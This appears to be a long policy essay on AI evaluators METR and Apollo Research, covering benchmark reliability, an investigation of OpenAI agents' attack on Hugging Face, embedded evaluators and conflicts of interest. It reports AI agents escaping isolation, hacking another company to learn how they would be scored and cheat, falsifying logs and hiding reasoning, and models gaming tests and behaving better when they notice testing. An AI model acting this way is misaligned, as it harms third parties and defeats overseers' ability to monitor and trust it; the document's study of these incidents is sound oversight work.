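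A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An experienced employee would often need less time for the same task.

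METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months, the figure Steinhardt cites. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information on METR's November 2026 update. According to that report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year with a seven-month doubling time and tenfold with a 3.6-month one.

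The update also tested work that computers cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose a research direction.

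### How much weight the number can bear

Most criticism of the time horizon concerns how few tasks METR uses to estimate it at the lengths that matter. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also criticises the shortage of long tasks, and adds that the chart hides how uncertain the estimates are.

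The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

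The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR had misjudged the human times by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

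Cheating by the models has made the problem much worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model that METR had tried with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
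| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper bound of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its best-known measure had failed, METR had to depend more on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

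The time horizon appeals to officials because it expresses a technical result in hours, which anyone can understand. It deserves their attention as a sign that AI agents are improving quickly at well-defined software tasks, but people have relied on it too heavily as a precise rating of a single model. If a regulator required extra safeguards above a 24-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under the other two. METR has been open about this problem. It has warned since May 2026 that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult. But far more people see the chart than read its caveats, and MIT Technology Review found that people had often misinterpreted it.

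### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published recommendations for independent investigations of such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to carry one out. This inquiry into the agents' behaviour involved METR in politics more directly than any of its benchmarks had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the inquiry in unusual detail.

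Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back when they said that their data were incomplete. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The Decoder reported what METR thought investigators needed in general, which makes it possible to compare its recommendations with what it got:

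| Access METR recommended | Access METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | It could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model most involved, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Read complete transcripts | It read about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interview staff | It spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
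| Search training data for similar incidents | The behaviour's origin in training was out of scope |

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI proposed the last question, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded subjects that a regulator would probably have wanted to start with: OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

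METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, so that they could cheat on it. Some also experimented on a small scale with falsifying the records of their own actions.

The investigators could not read millions of words themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. The agents made mistakes, some of which METR took a while to catch, and it expects that others remain. The agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR spot-checked their work but admitted that it had to defer to them substantially.

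OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from what it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. After the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review led to no changes in conclusions or tone.

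In a footnote, METR said that its work depended on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few organisations would admit this, and it is the best evidence in METR's record for the worry that evaluators soften their criticism to keep their access. No money changed hands, so the pressure came from METR's need for companies' cooperation.

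People used the report for different purposes. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both the report and OpenAI's account on the day they were published, and listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, discussed the investigation alongside a California bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs) in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argued for legislation because, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They thought METR was competent but lacked the power to investigate a company that refused, so they proposed a federal body that could compel documents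 and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators nearly the same ongoing access as an employee. These *embedded evaluators*, of which he named METR as an example, would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement straight away.

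Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said that evaluators needed technical expertise and independence, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could still require them to remove sensitive details. Both were right, and the first results showed how much Anthropic's power to require these removals matters.

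On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR estimated that the company's scores on the AECI benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

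METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. They have to decide whether to believe METR, so its independence matters more here than for a benchmark that others can recalculate.

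METR partly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, in a review published the same day as the company's August 2026 risk report. It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. In October it had also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, after a three-week test. These reports show that an evaluator given access by a company can still criticise it, though outsiders cannot know what METR would have written if it had not needed to be invited back.

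### The ties between METR and the companies

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked Amodei's proposal within days. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR had made a similar point about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, warning that the public should not treat it as "robust formal oversight".

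Gyges questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a research centre it shared with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

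*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a report for Axios, described more ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some people connected the evaluators with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its donors have put a great deal of money into AI safety.

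Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. But the administration favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself. One official said the companies had the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they wanted. The officials who distrusted METR may not be the ones who favoured self-regulation, but if closeness to the companies were the only problem, letting the companies inspect themselves would be worse. METR's association with effective altruism may therefore have counted against it separately.

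Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a researcher who has been mapping the funding of AI research, made the fullest case about money in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argued that billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities create organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were a charity called "Cleaner Futures".

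METR has a strong case that direct payments don't compromise its independence. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It has also tightened its rule on gifts from individuals. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to donations from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts came to less than half of its funding. Now, according to its donation page, it cannot accept gifts made by frontier company employees or at their direction. The change matters because these employees often own shares in their companies, so a damaging report could reduce the wealth they donate from.

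Transluce, the research lab that chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, chose to disclose its funding instead. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* records that Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations. These figures let readers judge the size of the conflict, which many nonprofits do not allow. Transluce also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But an evaluator that receives more than a third of its income from employees of two companies will find it hard to persuade a sceptical official that it would risk offending them.

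METR's ban does not cover every link in Bak-Coleman's chain. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but also pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, which he counts as an effective altruist charity. A foundation's wealth may depend on AI shares even if no AI employee makes the donation. METR also uses companies' models free of charge, and much of its work depends on access to them. However, it has a broad range of donors, and Bak-Coleman does not show that any of them changed a finding.

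Conflicts of interest from personal ties are harder to remedy than financial ones. METR says that assessing AI companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those companies, so it has to compete with them for staff. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that former company employees are well suited to the work. That is a good reason to hire such people, but it does not justify assigning them to evaluate their friends, spouses or recent employers. Even in a small field, evaluation organisations could require staff to wait a year before evaluating a former employer, or have a second organisation repeat the most sensitive parts of an assessment.

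METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. Bak-Coleman quotes the policy's test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published full details of its staff's potential conflicts. This standard is demanding because it covers appearances as well as conduct. However, METR applies the test itself, and the reactions of Gyges and some White House officials suggest that at least some outsiders would have materially less trust.

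### The evaluators' own standard

Outside evaluators have tried to settle such questions together through AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. METR contributed to it and was among the first to use it. Under the standard, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and evaluators must have a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts.

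Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines the standard clause by clause. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the past few years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

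Two of Bak-Coleman's examples involve METR. Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI and helped with the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list his recent job there. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed those discussions in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so it went further than the checklist required. But the disclosure gives readers a reason for doubt and no way to resolve it, so keeping the evaluator off the assessment would have been better.

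He also objects that the standard does not explicitly prohibit a company's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Other gaps concern friends and family, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the chance that an evaluator will write a favourable report to be invited back. METR's footnote about its relationship with OpenAI shows that this last pressure is real.

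The forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, deals with that pressure better than the checklist does. Its more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff acting in a personal capacity, asked for protection from retaliation and for funding arrangements that would keep evaluators solvent after an unflattering report. They also wanted each company to have several evaluators, with the same access as highly privileged employees and direct communication with the board. Companies would have to release evidence as well as findings, with redactions limited in time and purpose.

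The letter would help with access and payment. If several organisations had access, a company could not easily silence criticism by dropping one of them. But its only request about personal ties is that evaluators "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, which leaves Bak-Coleman's objections about job offers, friends and donors largely unanswered. Its proposals also depend on companies agreeing to them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR compares well with the letter's proposals on access and the freedom to publish conclusions, but less well on releasing evidence.

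The standards Bak-Coleman draws from medicine would be easy to adopt. Evaluators could declare jobs and consulting work from the past four years, and anyone negotiating for a job could step aside. His argument about philanthropy is harder to act on, because so much private wealth now depends on AI that banning donors with any stake in it might leave few. Government funding would avoid that problem but would make evaluators answerable to politicians, who also have preferences about the results.

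### Policy work, money and acquaintance

Most of the criticisms of METR have little to do with policy work. The marriage, the shared offices, the job talks and the donors' shareholdings would raise the same doubts about a research organisation that did no policy work. So would METR's need for companies to invite it back, a conflict of interest that comes from its research. Giving up policy work would fix none of these problems, but longer waiting periods, recusal and guaranteed funding might. Gyges's complaint about authority is a separate problem, because only a law could give METR or anyone else the power to inspect a company without its consent.

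Policy work matters more to the charge that METR is tied to effective altruism, because people in Washington may think the movement has a political programme as well as money. Officials could then see METR's choice of risks, and its support for outside inspection, as part of that programme. Doberstein's results suggest that this would reduce METR's credibility. METR's restraint about legislation does not seem to have prevented the suspicion, and an organisation cannot fully control which political camp others place it in.

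METR helped propose the policies that set capability thresholds, judges whether companies have crossed them, and helped write the standard by which evaluators show their independence. A government that adopted all of these ideas would be relying on METR's judgement at several points. None of this proves bias, and the people who understand a measurement best should help write rules that depend on it. But it would be wise for people outside this small group to review the thresholds and the standard, even if METR continued to do the measuring.

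Officials have trusted METR most when it offered something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as a method for assessing loss of control or a first-hand account of what OpenAI's agents did. The European AI Office pays for its technical help, and even Arnold and Llerena, who wanted a public investigator with legal powers, wanted METR's experts to assist that investigator. Doubts arose in the White House when the question was no longer whether METR could measure AI systems but whether it should be the one to check the companies that build them.

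## Apollo Research: a governance team inside a research company

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay, whereas METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments. Apollo became a business with investors in January 2026. It tests AI models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. It also sells software that monitors AI agents, and it has a governance team that advises governments. When Apollo recommends that the law require testing and monitoring, it is recommending services that it supplies.

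### The governance team and its work

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 and is still its chief executive. Its *About Apollo* page lists staff under science, monitoring and governance, and names three people in governance: Matteo Pistillo, Alejandro Ortega and Charlotte Stix, who leads the team. There may be others, but *The First Year of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) described the team as small.

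According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the team studies how people could lose control of AI systems, what happens as AI takes over AI research, and how companies use their own models internally, often before releasing them. It publishes papers on these subjects, answers government consultations and briefs officials who ask. Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists meetings with the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, several US intelligence agencies, the State Department and the staff of three congressional committees, among others. In May 2026 Apollo announced an office in Washington, citing growing interest from the US government.

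The technical staff supply much of what the governance team shows these officials. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the person it was working for. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, then cited the accompanying paper in a statement for a US Senate forum.

Apollo published that paper, so other researchers could examine it. It has also made several demonstrations that it shows only in private. There may be good security reasons for this, but an official who has watched one cannot ask an outside expert whether the test was fair. A vivid demonstration may also persuade people more than the underlying result justifies.

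### From an experiment to a recommendation

In its best-known experiment, from December 2024, Apollo tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page. Later work found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo reports that they appear better behaved when they reason about oversight, so a good score may mean only that the model noticed the test.

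In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) connected this problem to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The code requires rigorous evaluations, test methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers (for example, by underperforming on purpose) and safety margins for the remaining uncertainty. A developer that looks only at its models' answers will struggle to meet the first two requirements if the models can tell a test from real use. Apollo recommended giving outside evaluators deeper access to the models.

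By September Apollo had gone further, calling for evaluators to have the same access as employees, from training onwards. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

The experiments support most of this argument. If tests of finished models are unreliable, somebody should look at how the models were trained and what they do inside the company. But the experiments don't show who that should be. It could be a government institute with legal powers, or a company's own staff with strong protection for whistleblowers. Apollo argues that private evaluators can see confidential material and publish only their conclusions, and can spread scarce expertise across several developers. It adds that this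 works only if outside assessment becomes the norm, rather than a favour from one cooperative company. That is a sensible point about costs, but Apollo also has a commercial interest in making it, because such a norm could bring it more customers.

It is harder to tell how much Apollo has influenced the rules themselves. It says that its research on evaluations "informed our input" into the Code of Practice and several US bills, which leaves open whether anyone used that input. Public records confirm some of its participation. The US standards agency NIST hosts comments that Apollo sent to a federal consultation, and a Senate subcommittee invited Hobbhahn to testify. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, shares one of Apollo's conclusions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names Apollo among the evaluators that lack enough time and access to test models rigorously,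 and recommends that policymakers fix this.

None of that connects a particular clause to Apollo. Many organisations commented on the Code of Practice, and several had similar worries about models deceiving their testers. To show that Apollo influenced the text, someone would have to compare successive drafts with its submissions or ask the drafters where their wording came from.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

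Apollo's policy work is most visible in a hearing on "rogue AI" before a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was the senior Democrat. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. The committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists five witnesses: Chris Painter, METR's president; Hobbhahn; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit.

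Painter kept closest to reporting facts. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems doing. The fullest report of the hearing is Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the attack, and that those involved had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat. His written statement also discussed how to better anticipate such incidents.

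To show how quickly models are improving, Hobbhahn (2026) cites measurements in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He told senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". He then asked Congress to consider requiring embedded evaluations with employee-level access. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also recommended requirements for monitoring and control, human-readable records of models' reasoning, and an effort to make AI training as predictable as other kinds of engineering.

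Kokotajlo, who put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, asked for the most. In his opening statement (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he recommended that companies disclose far more and use much less of their computing power for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of theirs to it, and suggested 10% as an example. He thought the government should intervene because the companies had talked about slowing down without doing so.

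Kokotajlo was also blunter than METR about the terms of its inquiry at OpenAI. He said METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. METR had published the same limits, but in the careful language of an organisation that hopes to be invited back, a concern Kokotajlo did not have.

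He was, however, connected to another witness. In January Apollo had named him its first *mission director*, a board member with special responsibility for its public purpose. His opening statement mentioned his time at OpenAI and his nonprofit but not Apollo. Whether or not he still held the seat in September, senators who heard him and Hobbhahn give similar warnings would have had reason to want to know about the appointment.

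In the accounts by Liu and LaCasse, the senators argued far more about what to do than about whether the witnesses were right. Kim worried that companies might leave many incidents unreported. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would help China, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

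Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems might communicate in ways that people could not follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand. Asked how anyone could monitor such a system, he said there was no reliable technical solution yet and training other models to interpret it would be "very brittle". Hobbhahn runs a company that sells monitoring software, so this answer is some evidence that he was not using the hearing to advertise.

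Hawley was more interested in liability, Ohm's subject. Ohm proposed that companies be liable without proof of fault when their agents cause deaths, serious injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley put it more simply: "if you break it, you pay for it." He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were already planning a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on AI developers whose agents hack other people's systems. The next day, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it.

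Hawley almost certainly supported AI legislation before the testimony. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. His position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Because a friendly chairman had chosen the witnesses' subject, the hearing is weak evidence of how Apollo would fare with officials who oppose regulation. But it suggests that senators of both parties were willing to treat Apollo's chief executive as an authority on a technical question, even while he was asking them to pass a law.

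### Becoming a company

Apollo started under a *fiscal sponsor*, an existing charity that handles a project's legal and financial affairs. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a *public benefit corporation*, a company that has shareholders and can make profits but binds itself to a stated public purpose. The main reasons it gave were that AI companies wanted more of its research and evaluations than it could supply as a nonprofit, and that it expected safety to become a large market, which it intended to help shape.

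The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first round of funding, which was to pay for the monitoring product. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so that charitable money would not pass to shareholders. The nonprofit was to spend its remaining funds on its original mission. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of the governance work and some of the research.

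To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved certain board seats for mission directors, who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time. The third was a mission seat, and the sixth will be another if the board grows that large. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes on a board of three or six, but only a fifth on a board of five. They can raise an alarm inside the company, but the other directors can outvote them if the board decides by simple majority.

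Apollo's main product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. One part blocks or redirects an agent that is about to do something undesirable, and another lets customers review what their agents have done. Monitoring researchers develop the methods, product staff turn them into software, and experience with customers informs further research. This could improve the science, because customers' agents make mistakes that nobody would think to stage in a laboratory. It may also draw researchers towards problems that customers will pay to solve, and the problems of ordinary coding agents only partly overlap with scheming.

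The change also affects Apollo's freedom to campaign. The US limits on lobbying by charities do not apply to companies, so a company can lobby without setting up a separate arm. Apollo's published governance work is mostly research and advice, and Hobbhahn's testimony at a committee's invitation is very different from a lobbying campaign. But if Apollo campaigned for a law, the same leaders would run the campaign, the research and the product.

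### Paid evaluations and the rules on conflicts of interest

Two months before the change, Apollo published some of its internal rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo argues that evaluation should become an industry like other established ones, and that companies should therefore pay evaluators a fair market price. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result or if its findings would be misrepresented. It accepts no other grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.

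These rules deal well with the crudest ways of buying a positive report. Unlike METR's approach, charging a fee also doesn't leave an evaluator dependent on donors who may own AI shares. But a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, even if the fee for this one was fixed in advance. Auditors have the same problem with the companies they audit.

The published rules also have gaps that matter more now that Apollo has investors and a product. They restrict investments in Apollo by the companies it evaluates, but they don't restrict Apollo's investors from backing those companies. They also don't cover a company that both buys Watcher and commissions an evaluation, since a software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment. If Apollo evaluated such a company's safeguards, it could end up assessing its own product.

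Apollo has another set of norms for communicating its science. It promises to report findings truthfully and accurately, to invite peer review, and to offer "justifiable, grounded policy proposals derived from our work". The last promise implies that research should lead to policy and not the other way round. That is the right principle, but Apollo names no procedure for enforcing it. Apollo also treats every new project as highly confidential until someone makes the case for sharing it. This is a reasonable precaution with dangerous research, but it makes it hard for outsiders to see which results Apollo chose not to publish.

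Hobbhahn's recommendations to Congress overlapped heavily with what Apollo does:

| What Hobbhahn recommended | Apollo's interest |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluations by independent researchers | Apollo was preparing to provide them |
| Monitoring and control of AI systems | Apollo sells monitoring software |
| Reasoning that people can read | Apollo's tests are easier when it is readable |
| Making AI training more predictable | Apollo's main research programme studies how training affects scheming |

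This overlap does not make the recommendations wrong. People who think monitoring is important are likely both to recommend it and to build it. Apollo's advice also predates its product. *Our Current Policy Positions*, written when Apollo was a nonprofit, already called for evaluations throughout a system's life and for a flourishing sector of outside evaluators. It also supported certifying evaluators and "evaluating the evaluators", which would put Apollo itself under scrutiny. However, Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, so it could have had a commercial motive from the start.

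Apollo's commercial interest is likely to matter most in the details of a law. A legislature that required monitoring would have to decide which systems to cover, how good the monitors must be and who counts as a qualified evaluator. Each choice could enlarge Apollo's market or keep out a competitor, and legislators would need technical advice on all of them. Apollo's philanthropic funding gives the governance team some protection from sales targets, but Hobbhahn, who gave the testimony, also appears under "Monitoring & Product" on Apollo's staff page. Apollo could reduce the problem by stating that interest whenever it recommends such a rule, and by declining to evaluate any company that uses its software. Legislators could also get a second opinion from someone who sells neither monitoring software nor evaluations.

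Apollo was at least open about its plans. The day before the hearing, it published a post arguing for embedded evaluators and said in it that it had been working towards becoming one. It got the chance to do so seven weeks later.

### Inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to set its own priorities within that run. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks more like contract work.

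Apollo's part of the pilot has six people working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions they will investigate: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

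*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo can also explain how any removals and limits affect its conclusions, a right it calls *meta-transparency*.

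These terms resemble METR's at Anthropic and have the same weakness, since readers cannot judge evidence they never see. The rule on conversations could be a serious obstacle because employees often know about problems that are never written down. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought OpenAI had picked good evaluators but had not kept Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

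On the day of the hearing, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo nevertheless accepted less access than Hobbhahn had asked Congress to require, and called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

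Refusing might have put pressure on OpenAI but would have left outsiders knowing even less. By accepting and complaining in public, Apollo has shown that it will criticise a company while working inside it. But OpenAI may get credit for inviting evaluators who cannot reach a conclusion. If the two reports are inconclusive, officials will need to attribute that to the access Apollo was given rather than take it as reassurance about the models.

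### The criticism of scheming research

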